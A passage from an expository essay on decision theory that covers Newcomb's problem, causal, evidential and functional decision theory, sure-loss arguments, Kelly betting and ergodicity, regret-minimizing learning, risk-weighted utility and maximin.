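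Yet taking both boxes dominates taking one, since together they always hold $1,000 more than box B alone. Unlike smoking, which affects how long the smoker lives, the act here is only evidence about what box B contains. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would bring about, so they take both boxes. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good the news of having performed it would be, so they take one.

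One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2010) call this the best-known argument for evidential decision theory and stress that everyone can know in advance which choice brings the better return.

Two-boxers' own preferences strengthen the taunt. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if, before the predictor made her forecast, someone offered a causal decision theorist a binding contract to take one box, she would eagerly sign, because signing would cause the million to be there. By her own calculation, she should pay up to $979,000 to protect herself from her own decision procedure.

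### Were the two-boxers offered less?

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, replied to the taunt in the title that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million." Nearly every two-boxer had a choice between $1,000 and nothing and took the $1,000, while nearly every one-boxer had a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and took the smaller sum.

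Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports Lewis with a case he calls Bluecomb. It uses the same boxes, but an observer fills the opaque one for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Each month blue-eyed Blue takes one box and makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is far richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind every month, and Green could not have done better. Wells thinks Newcomb's predictor is no different from this observer. She might work from a brain scan and fill the box for people with some neural property that one-boxers tend to have.

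Wells accepts that differences in wealth can sometimes show who chose better. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and people can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Everyone had the same opportunities, so those who paid did worse on average because of their own choices.

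He then adds a predictor to this game and turns the taunt against evidential decision theorists. After the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it, and sets a light:

- If the box holds the check and she expects the agent to take it for free, she turns the light on.
- If it holds the bill and she expects the agent to pay, she turns the light off.
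- Otherwise she tosses a second coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. The example assumes that the predictor is never wrong. An evidential decision theorist who saw the light on would reason that people who pay for the box always get the check and net $3,000, while those who take it for free average only $2,667. With the light off, payers lose $3,667 on average and the others lose $4,000. So she would pay for the box whatever she saw, and lose $2,000 on average. Because she foresees this, she pays the $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and averages a loss of $1,000. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free whatever he sees, and averages a gain of $1,000. Unequal opportunities can't explain this gap, because a fair coin toss determined what went in the box.

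*Riches and Rationality*, by Gallow, suggests another way for causal decision theorists to connect riches with good choices. The two-boxer in his dialogue concludes that the sign of a rational choice is how much wealth it creates, not how much the chooser ends up with. Taking both boxes always creates $1,000.

Ahmed (2019) argues in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* that the two-boxers' appeal to a lack of opportunity conflicts with what philosophers usually say about a different puzzle, in which a hidden controller would have forced a person's choice if the person had not made it unaided. More fundamentally, the two sides disagree about what belongs to an agent's circumstances. Two-boxers count the contents of box B as a circumstance, like eye color, while one-boxers count them as part of what goes with the choice. Lewis called the dispute a "standoff."

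### A predictor is not a lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a bad procedure can make its users rich. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers always pick the act that comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor rewarded only those people and punished everyone else, they would prosper, but this would prove nothing about how to choose. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reason. She is therefore rewarding an act that every agent can perform.

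Under their own proposal, functional decision theory, an agent treats her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. An accurate predictor must have some model of that function. So when she imagines choosing differently, she also imagines a different prediction, and she takes one box. Similarly, suppose she and an exact psychological twin must each decide whether to cooperate, and each would get $1,000,000 if both did but only $1,000 if neither did. She cooperates because she expects the same reasoning to lead them both to the same choice.

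But Yudkowsky and Soares also ignore differences in wealth when they think the cause is wrong. They describe an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, smokers average $11,000 and abstainers $990,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares still say that the agent should smoke, because a lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's reasoning.

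That verdict is very plausible, but it means that functional decision theorists don't judge a procedure by average winnings either. They first need to know which correlations between acts and results should count. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacks them on this point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), with a case in which two predictors always make the same forecasts, one by simulating the agent and the other by checking for a gene. A functional decision theorist would take one box from the first predictor and two from the second, although the boxes would hold the same money in both cases.

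### Why no procedure wins everywhere

For any decision procedure, we can imagine a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to everyone except the people who use that procedure. Its users get nothing, whatever act it selects, so no procedure gets the best results in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this, and it applies to their own theory.

Lewis found a limit on how a predictor can do this. Suppose the predictor announces that she will leave the million only for people who make whichever choice evidential decision theorists consider irrational.

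1. If that choice is taking one box, then one-boxers will find the million, and evidential decision theorists will favor taking one box. So it isn't the irrational choice after all.
2. If it is taking both boxes, then two-boxers will find the million, and the same thing happens.
3. If neither choice is irrational, she never leaves a million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, which makes taking one box irrational.

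Every case ends in a contradiction, so nobody could carry out this policy. A predictor can make evidential decision theorists poorer *by their own estimate when they choose* only by surprising them or by punishing them for being evidential decision theorists.

This suggests restricting the test to "fair" problems. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They say they know of no fair problem in which a functional decision theorist does worse than a rival, but they admit they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone makes a copy of Fiona, a functional decision theorist, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. This game seems fair because only behavior matters, yet Fiona always loses.

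Critics object to the word "depends". Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on the paper, notes that causal decision theorists would deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent does not control. If dependence is instead a matter of evidence, evidential decision theorists will often do better. MacAskill (2019) makes the same complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Each camp thinks that its own choice has the highest expected utility, so saying that functional decision theorists "win" the classic cases assumes the answer.

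The critics seem right about this, though both sides agree about the money. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in our world if they followed functional decision theory, but he would still prefer to build a causal decision theorist that cares about others. If each twin in a prisoner's dilemma cares about the other's payoff as much as her own, cooperating is better whatever the other twin does, so they don't need a new theory of choice to cooperate.

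### Before or after the agent sees the bomb

Even when the payoffs are fixed, which decision procedure does best can depend on which agents are compared. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse.

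Suppose that one house in ten has termites. People disposed to pay lose $100,900 on average ($100,000 from termites and $900 from payments), while people disposed to refuse lose $100,000. Among those who receive the letter, however, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying is evidence that her house has no termites. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse, because paying does not affect whether the house has termites.

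The choice of standpoint matters more in MacAskill's Bomb case. An agent must take the left box or the right one. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that the agent can see, and anyone who takes Left will burn to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take Right. If she had expected the agent to take Left, she would have put no bomb there. A functional decision theorist takes Left and burns to death, because people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there, and so almost always save $100. MacAskill thinks this is absurd, because an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the one with the better result.

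Abram Demski, a researcher who defends theories of this kind, replies that we should judge a policy by its expected utility under the prior for the whole problem, which is the set of probabilities the agent holds before learning what is in the boxes. By that measure, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski adds that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents get into it, so that we can count the agents who never see a bomb.

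A 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to reconcile the opposing camps. It argues that everyone agrees it would be beneficial to commit beforehand to refusing blackmail, or to taking Left, but that the camps disagree about whether carrying out a good commitment is rational once doing so has become harmful. MacAskill similarly thinks that a causal decision theorist can consider defecting the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and still consider a cooperator the right sort of person to be.

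Distinguishing the choice of a procedure from the choice of an act resolves much of the disagreement. Someone who picks a procedure before any predictor has studied it has good reason to consider what it commits them to. But someone who already sees the bomb is choosing an act, and statistics about people who never saw one don't seem like a good reason to burn.

### Sure loss

A procedure passes a more modest test if it never leads its user into a certain loss. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

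The agent loses money because it has given rain and no rain probabilities of 60% each, which add up to 120%. It could also lose money if its probabilities added up to less than 100%. If it valued each ticket at 40 cents, the bookmaker could buy both for 80 cents and collect $1.

If the two probabilities add up to 100%, the bookmaker can't do this. Let the rain ticket cost p dollars and the other ticket 1 − p dollars, and suppose the agent buys x rain tickets and y of the others, where a negative number means the agent sells tickets.

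- If it rains, the agent's net gain is (x − y)(1 − p).
- If it stays dry, the net gain is −(x − y)p.

These can't both be losses, so no combination of tickets at those prices loses money in every state. An agent whose probabilities obey the rules in this way is *coherent*, which protects it from certain loss.

Coherence doesn't secure any good result. In a town where it rains on 90% of days, a coherent agent might be convinced that the chance of rain is 1%. Each day it would willingly pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is no rain, and it would lose 89 cents on average. An incoherent agent who pays $1.20 in total for a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket loses only 20 cents a day. The coherent agent also maximizes expected utility according to its own prior, which is the measure Demski proposes, so an agent can meet that standard and still go broke if its prior is bad enough.

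### Whether winning is enough

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) turn this into a general argument in *Winning isn't enough*. As AI safety researchers, they had often heard that we should choose between theories of rationality by picking the one that wins. They think "winning" offers very little guidance on any reading they can find.

Proponents of this view say that sure-loss arguments show at most that a sensible agent behaves *as if* it had some prior and some utilities. The arguments don't show that the agent must write down exact probabilities and maximize, or give a reason to prefer one prior over another. An agent can use a set of probabilities, as the sailor did when she put the chance of a seaworthy boat between 30% and 70%, and still avoid certain loss. It can do this by ruling out every plan that some other plan beats under every probability in the set, then choosing freely among the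 rest.

A procedure's track record doesn't by itself show that the procedure will work in a new case. As Clifton and DiGiovanni point out, "go with your gut" may work well for judging people's characters and badly for picking stocks. To trust it in a new case, one needs a view about why it worked before, and if only another track record supports that view, the same problem arises for that record. They also don't think intuitive verdicts can measure performance. They conclude that everyone also relies on principles that performance can't justify, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

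One critic answered that people keep Occam's razor because it has worked, and would drop it if it stopped working. The post already contains a reply to this, an example from Yudkowsky. The hypothesis that Occam's razor works until October 8, 2007 and then fails fits all the evidence up to that date as well as the hypothesis that it keeps working. The main reason to reject the first hypothesis is that it is more complicated, which is an appeal to Occam's razor.

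In another reply to *Winning isn't enough*, a commenter said the post has no real opponent, because they knew of nobody who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to tell an agent what to do. The authors answered that arguments from sure loss and from past success are common. The commenter has a point, since one can treat avoiding sure loss as a minimum requirement without expecting it to pick out a single procedure. For example, a 60-cent price for both tickets is a mistake whatever one's prior.

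One objection concerns agents who use sets of probabilities and keep revising their plans. Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain between 30% and 70%. On Monday someone offers the agent a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains. The ticket is worth 70 cents if the chance of rain is 70%, so the agent may buy it. On Tuesday someone offers a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. This ticket is worth 70 cents if the chance of rain is 30%, so the agent may buy it too. Each purchase was permissible when the agent made it, but together they lose the agent 20 cents whether or not it rains.

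In reply to a commenter, the authors acknowledged that an agent that plans afresh at every step could run into this kind of trouble. They propose that the agent also rule out any still-permissible act that its earlier self would have recognized as part of a dominated plan. The agent would then decline the second ticket on Tuesday. This check gives the earlier standpoint some authority over the present one, but far less than a functional decision theorist gives it. It only chooses among acts that the agent's present probabilities allow, so it would never require anyone to take the box with the bomb.

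## The view that good decisions pay off in the long run

Many people expect a sound decision procedure to do more than avoid a certain loss. Under certain conditions, which are narrower than they first appear, an agent that keeps choosing well will almost certainly end up doing well. Bad luck can still spoil any one choice, but under these conditions good and bad luck roughly cancel out over many choices.

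### The law of large numbers

Suppose an agent can repeatedly take a bet that gains 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. After n independent bets, the average total is n, but the standard deviation of the total is only 10√n, because some wins and losses offset each other.

| Number of bets | Average total | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of being behind |
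|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 16% |
| 400 | 400 | 200 | 2% |
| 900 | 900 | 300 | 0.1% |

The percentages assume that the totals follow a bell curve. A single bet is little better than a coin toss, but an agent that takes 400 of them is very likely to come out ahead. This is an instance of the law of large numbers, under which the probability that the average gain per bet is close to the expected gain approaches 1 as the number of independent bets grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, William Feller used this law in 1968 to argue for maximizing expected utility.

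*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, notes that the long-run argument covers a series of different decisions as well as repetitions of the same bet, as long as the decisions are independent and their probabilities and utilities are not too extreme.

However, an agent needs enough in reserve to keep betting through its losses. After one of the bets above, it has a 5% chance of being at least 15 units down, and after 67 bets, it has a 5% chance of being at least 67 units down. An agent with only 50 units in reserve might therefore run out before the 400th bet.

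Limiting the stakes also matters. If the agent takes the 400 bets and then bets 1,000 units on a fair coin toss, its chance of a net loss rises from 2% to about 50%.

Risks shared across bets are a less obvious problem. Suppose 1% of the variance in each bet comes from a cause that affects all the bets in the same way, such as the state of the economy. Taking more bets doesn't average out that part, so the chance of being behind never falls below 16%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example. If one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria may have spread.

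Philosophers have also objected that a probability of 1 is not certainty, since a fair coin could in principle land tails forever. That seems a small worry next to the others. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* makes a better objection, that the law only describes the limit. An agent could start by minimizing expected utility, switch to maximizing it later, and have the same average in the limit as one that always maximized it. So the argument works only with figures for a finite number of choices, like those in the table, and an agent that will actually make that many.

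### When wealth compounds

The textbook describes a startup that has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and an 80% chance of paying back nothing. Suppose two investors each back a new startup of this kind every year for ten years, which is the option with the highest expected payoff each time. The first investor receives £100,000 a year and invests it. She has an 89% chance of at least one success, which is enough to match the £1,000,000 she would have had by leaving the money in a bank at zero interest. The second investor starts with a single sum and reinvests everything each year. He goes bankrupt unless all ten startups succeed, which has a chance of about one in ten million.

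Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, use a gamble that never bankrupts anyone. The gambler's wealth rises by 50% if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails. On average, wealth rises by 5% per toss, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Since heads and tails come up about equally often in the long run, typical wealth shrinks by 10% every two tosses, or about 5% per toss.

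After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with $100 have an average of about $13,150, but the median gambler has 52 cents. More than half of that average comes from the gamblers who get at least 71 heads, about one in 60,000.

The law of large numbers still holds, but it applies to sums, and this gambler's wealth is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The average change in the logarithm of wealth is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053 a round, so over a long run the gambler is almost certain to lose nearly everything.

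She can avoid this by staking less. In 1956, John Kelly worked out how much to stake, while studying a gambler with inside information about horse races. Let f be the fraction of her wealth that she stakes each round.

1. A head multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f, and a tail multiplies it by 1 − 0.4f.
2. One of each multiplies it by (1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f².
3. This is largest when 0.1 − 0.4f = 0, so f = 0.25.
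4. At that stake, two rounds multiply her wealth by 1.0125, which is growth of about 0.6% a round.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Financial Portfolios* (2019) gives the general formula p/a − (1 − p)/b, where p is the probability of winning, a is the fraction of the stake lost on a losing bet, and b is the fraction gained on a winning one. Here it gives 0.5/0.4 − 0.5/0.5 = 0.25 again.

| Share of wealth staked | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round | Median after 100 rounds, from $100 | Chance of being ahead after 100 rounds |
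|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | −5.1% | $0.52 | 14% |
| Half | 2.5% | 0% | $100 | 46% |
| A quarter (Kelly) | 1.25% | 0.62% | $186 | 69% |
| An eighth | 0.63% | 0.47% | $159 | 82% |

Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that a Kelly bettor will almost surely beat any gambler with a different strategy in the long run, by a factor that grows exponentially (*Cover's Rebalancing Option With Discrete Hindsight Optimization*, 2019). This guarantee is strong, but the run may have to be very long. In this gamble, the Kelly bettor still has a 31% chance of being behind after 100 rounds and about a 4% chance after 1,000.

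### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson thought that Kelly's stake would not be right for everyone, even over an infinitely long run. According to *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives*, he and Robert Merton showed that the growth-optimal strategy maximizes expected utility only for people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth.

In the coin gamble, someone whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth should stake about an eighth of her wealth each round. She gives up some growth to lose less in bad runs. If only 40 of the 100 tosses land heads, she ends with $52 of an initial $100, while a Kelly bettor who started with the same amount ends with $20.

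At the other extreme, someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything. A commenter in *meetup notes ole peters on ergodicity* points out that looking further ahead doesn't change this. Average wealth after n rounds is the starting sum multiplied by (1 + 0.05f)ⁿ, which is largest at f = 1 for every n.

*Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* replies that the advantage of such strategies comes from events whose probability shrinks towards zero. A person who stakes everything will almost surely end up with less than a Kelly bettor, even by her own measure.

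Both points are correct, and they don't conflict. Breiman's result concerns how often the Kelly bettor comes out ahead, while Samuelson's also takes into account how much the gamblers win or lose. Few people accept the case for staking everything, because hardly anyone values the ten-millionth dollar as much as the first. But the person who stakes an eighth seems sensible. She will almost surely fall behind a Kelly bettor one day, but that gives her little reason to take more risk now.

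### The dispute over ergodicity

The physicist Ole Peters thinks that examples like the coin gamble undermine much of economics. He and Adamou call a quantity ergodic when its expected value equals its average over time. The gambler's wealth is not ergodic, since its expected value grows by 5% a round while nearly every gambler's wealth shrinks. They argue that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility," because an expected value is an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen. They think an individual should instead maximize the long-run growth rate of her actual wealth, an approach they call ergodicity economics.

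Economists have responded sharply. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticized Peters in *Nature Physics*, in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. In its announcement, *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published in prestigious journal*, Wakker and Wang's university, Erasmus School of Economics, describes Peters's work as resting entirely on "elementary misunderstandings". *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) objects that the field's papers rarely appear in economics journals and that Peters cites a review article for a claim it doesn't contain.

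The coin gamble is a good argument against maximizing expected *money*, which economists gave up long ago. Daniel Bernoulli proposed maximizing expected utility instead in the 1720s, and a person with logarithmic utility would refuse to stake everything on this coin. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, a paper on Peters's side of the dispute, accepts that its criterion is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithm.

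Peters and Adamou go too far when they write that expected utility maximizers are guaranteed to lose utility over time unless their utility function matches the way their wealth grows. The person who stakes an eighth has a utility function that doesn't match, but her wealth almost surely grows, at about 0.47% a round, though more slowly than the Kelly bettor's.

Unlike orthodox theory, their approach predicts that people will become more or less cautious depending on whether their gains add up or multiply. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* supports this with an experiment in which participants behaved as if they had roughly logarithmic utility when gains multiplied and roughly linear utility when gains added up. This is evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't settle whether they ought to maximize growth.

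### Learning without knowing the odds

Kelly's formula needs the true odds. If the gambler believes the fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, the formula tells her to stake 70% of her wealth, and her typical wealth shrinks by 1.4% a round. *Cover's Rebalancing Option With Discrete Hindsight Optimization* points out that a real investor doesn't know what the Kelly bet is.

Some learning procedures come with guarantees that involve no odds at all. Suppose an agent has N experts, who may be people, programs or fixed rules such as "always open the left door". In each of T rounds, it follows one expert and then sees how much each expert's advice cost, on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard method, multiplicative weights, works like this:

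1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Pick an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follow that expert's advice.
3. After seeing the losses, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number.
4. Return to step 2 for the next round.

For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, a good choice of η is about 0.043. Losing a full unit then cuts an expert's weight by about 4%, and an expert 100 units behind the leader has about 1/73 of the leader's weight.

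The proof tracks the experts' total weight. Let L be the agent's total expected loss and L* the best expert's total loss.

- The total weight starts at N and ends no lower than the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−ηL*).
- In a round where the agent's expected loss is ℓ, the total weight is multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). (This step uses a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma.)
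- Over all T rounds, then, e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
- Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
- Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely √(T ln N / 2).

The left-hand side is the agent's expected regret relative to the best single expert. For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, it is at most about 107 units in total, or about a hundredth of a unit per round. The proof does not require the rounds to be independent or the future to resemble the past, so the bound holds even if an adversary chose every loss in advance.

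However, even the best expert may do badly. If it loses 9,000 units, the agent may lose 9,107 and still satisfy the guarantee. Suppose the prize in the two-door game alternates between left and right for 10,000 rounds, and the only experts are "always left" and "always right". Each expert fails 5,000 times, so an agent that also fails 5,000 times has no regret, even though alternating in step with the prize would have won every round.

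The agent could add "alternate" as a third expert. The bound grows slowly as experts are added, because it depends on the logarithm of N. Going from ten experts to a million raises it only from 107 to 263 units. But an agent can't cover every possibility this way. With one expert for each possible sequence of 10,000 doors, some expert would be perfect, but the bound would be 5,887 units, which is worse than the 5,000 the agent would expect to lose by tossing a coin.

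### When the environment reacts

Regret is also a misleading measure when the agent's choices affect what happens later. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that standard regret compares the agent with someone who secretly plays a different action from the agent's each round while the environment keeps responding to the agent's real actions, a position nobody could be in.

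In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The opponent cooperates at first and then copies the agent's previous move. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 300 points, and one that always defects earns 104, with 5 from the first round and 1 from each of the other 99.

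The standard measure of regret favors the defector. The cooperator has a regret of 200, because defecting against an opponent who cooperated 100 times would have earned 500 points instead of 300. The defector has no regret, because cooperating would have earned less in every round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that this kind of regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

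Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead. Policy regret compares the agent's loss with what the agent would have lost if it had followed the other policy from the start and the environment had reacted to that policy. By this measure, the cooperator does 196 points better than the defector.

This is a better measure, but it is much harder to guarantee a low value. They prove that for any learning procedure, some environment makes its policy regret grow in proportion to T. The proof takes only a few lines:

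1. Choose an action that the procedure has some probability p of taking in the first round.
2. Let every round after the first cost 1 if the agent began with that action, and 0 otherwise, whatever it does later.
3. The agent then expects to lose about pT. Had it stuck to any other action from the start, it would have lost nothing.

With two actions, one must have p of at least ½, so the agent's expected loss is at least half the maximum possible loss. Its standard regret is zero because no later choice matters. The bad first move leads to a trap, a situation in which no later action can recover the lost value.

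An agent can achieve low policy regret if the environment's reactions depend only on the agent's last m actions, as with the opponent who copies the previous move. Arora and colleagues adapt an ordinary learning procedure to this setting by making it repeat each action for a block of rounds and learn only from the block's average loss. Actions from earlier blocks can distort at most the first m rounds of each block, so the average mostly reflects how the environment responds to the repeated action. Against the copying opponent, a learner would find that blocks of cooperation yield about 3 points a round and blocks of defection about 1.

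The agent learns more slowly this way because it gets one lesson per block instead of one per round. A regret bound that grows like T^(1/2) becomes a policy-regret bound that grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the bound over a million rounds is 10,000 units instead of 1,000. The regret per round still approaches zero, so in forgetful environments a good procedure does lead to good results in the long run.

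### One choice

The long run may seem irrelevant to a choice that an agent makes only once. The philosopher David Papineau (2008), answering a question about a dice game that costs $2 and pays $6 on a six, wrote that long-run results are irrelevant to whether a single bet is rational.

Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets, which together have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of a loss. Samuelson proved that accepting the hundred bets is inconsistent with expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. He would then be better off without the hundredth bet, however the first 99 turned out. Given that, the same is true of the 99th, and so on down to the first.

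The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory permits the colleague's answer. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she argues that two people can agree about how good and how likely each outcome is, and still reasonably disagree about whether a chance of something better is worth a risk of something worse. On her theory, an agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p².

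With that function, and if each dollar is equally valuable to him, the colleague's single bet is worth −$100 + 0.5² × $300 = −$25, so he should refuse it. Two bets are worth −$12.50 in total, but three are worth about $9. As the number of bets grows, the value per bet rises towards $50, the ordinary expected gain.

In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) uses this convergence to argue against Buchak. People face many small gambles over their lives, such as choosing between a reliable lunch and a risky one, or between cycling to work and taking an unreliable train. If they choose a plan for the whole series and stick to it, following Buchak's theory means acting almost exactly like an expected utility maximizer. The colleague should therefore accept the single bet too, because it is one of a lifetime of bets.

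A defender of Buchak could let agents consider their choices one at a time or in small groups. Thoma answers that the theory would then give little guidance. For example, the same cautious person would cycle if she considered her journeys two at a time but take the train if she considered them three at a time.

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson replies that the convergence has important exceptions. It can fail when the options have equal expected value, the stakes are high, the agent is averse to risk in certain ways, or the agent is near the end of life.

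The series may also have to be extremely long. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain, or take a 1% chance of curing 101. Wilkinson writes that with r(p) = p², eleven repetitions are enough to make the gamble the better option, but this seems to be a mistake. The chance of at least one success in eleven tries is 10.5%, so eleven gambles are worth about 0.105² × 101 ≈ 1.1 cures, while the safe option provides 11. The gamble becomes better only after more than 300,000 donations.

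Thoma's argument therefore gives people a reason to take small, frequent gambles with a clear advantage, such as the colleague's bet. It is much weaker when the stakes are large, the choice is rare, or the advantage is slight.

Baron and Hershey's heart operation is a large, rare choice for the patient but a routine one for the surgeon. If a surgeon operates on 1,000 such men, between 63 and 97 will very probably die, but the surgeon can be almost certain that the group will gain years of life overall. The patient has only one operation, and the group's gain does him no good if he dies. He can still have a reason to choose surgery that doesn't depend on the other 999 patients. Even with the cautious risk function r(p) = p², surgery is worth 0.92² × 15 ≈ 12.7 years to him, compared with 10 years without it.

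## The view that a procedure should secure the worst case

The sailor who couldn't settle on a single probability that the boat was seaworthy needed another rule for choosing. She could pick the act with the best worst-case result, which is staying at home. Decision theorists call this rule maximin because it maximizes the minimum.

The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions around this idea. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he considered the rule generally reasonable when the decision maker has no prior or doesn't know what it is. Harry, the doctor who couldn't estimate any of his probabilities, follows it when he leaves the tremor untreated and risks his patient's foot rather than a hand.

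The rule appeals to people who distrust their probabilities. A bettor who is sure it hardly ever rains can maximize expected utility and go broke, but the sailor who stays home for the year gets at least 100, however wrong she is about the odds. She can get less only if her table leaves out a state or gives the wrong value for an outcome.

### The minimax theorem

An agent can sometimes raise its worst-case expected payoff by choosing at random. Suppose it plays the game below against an opponent who loses whatever the agent wins. The players choose at the same time, and the numbers are the agent's payoffs.

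| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Top | 2 | −1 |
| Agent plays Bottom | −1 | 1 |

Each row has a floor of −1. Now let the agent play Top with probability p.

- Against Left, it expects 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.
- Against Right, it expects −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p.

Raising p increases the figure against Left and lowers the figure against Right, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, which is at p = 2/5. Both are then 0.2.

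The agent needs no beliefs about the opponent to rely on this. Both columns give it 0.2 in expectation, so any mixture of them does too, whether the opponent chooses by habit, by whim or by studying earlier rounds. This holds even if the opponent knows that the agent plays Top two-fifths of the time, but not if the opponent knows which row the agent's random draw has picked in the current round. A predictor who could forecast the draw, as in Newcomb's problem, would win 1 from the agent in every round.

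No strategy secures an expected payoff above 0.2, because both rows yield exactly 0.2 on average when the opponent plays Left two-fifths of the time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player game of this kind with finitely many options, the highest expected payoff one player can secure equals the lowest to which the other player can limit it. This result is called the minimax theorem.

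The agent can still lose 1 in any single round. If the opponent always plays Left, the agent loses 60% of the time and has about a 9% chance of being behind after 100 rounds. The agent also gives up a lot for its security, since it could win 2 a round from that opponent by always playing Top.

Wald treated a statistician's problem as a game of the same kind, in which nature picks the state. He showed that, under fairly general conditions, the minimax solution also maximizes expected utility under the "least favorable" prior, the one for which the highest achievable expected utility is lowest. In the game above, that prior gives Left a probability of 2/5. An opponent who profits from the agent's losses might well choose those odds, but the weather has no such motive, so the argument for caution against nature has to rest on the agent's ignorance.

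### Sets of probabilities

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a kind of ignorance that a single probability can't represent. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. A person can win $100 by betting on the color of a ball drawn from either urn. Many people don't care which color they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A. If they prefer black from A to black from B, they should think black has less than a 50% chance in B. By the same reasoning, they should think the same about red. The two chances must add up to 100%, so no probability fits these preferences.

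Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that such a person values each bet by its lowest expected utility across a set of priors. If the share of black balls in urn B might be anything from 30% to 70%, the lowest expected payout of a bet on either color is $30 for urn B, compared with $50 for urn A.

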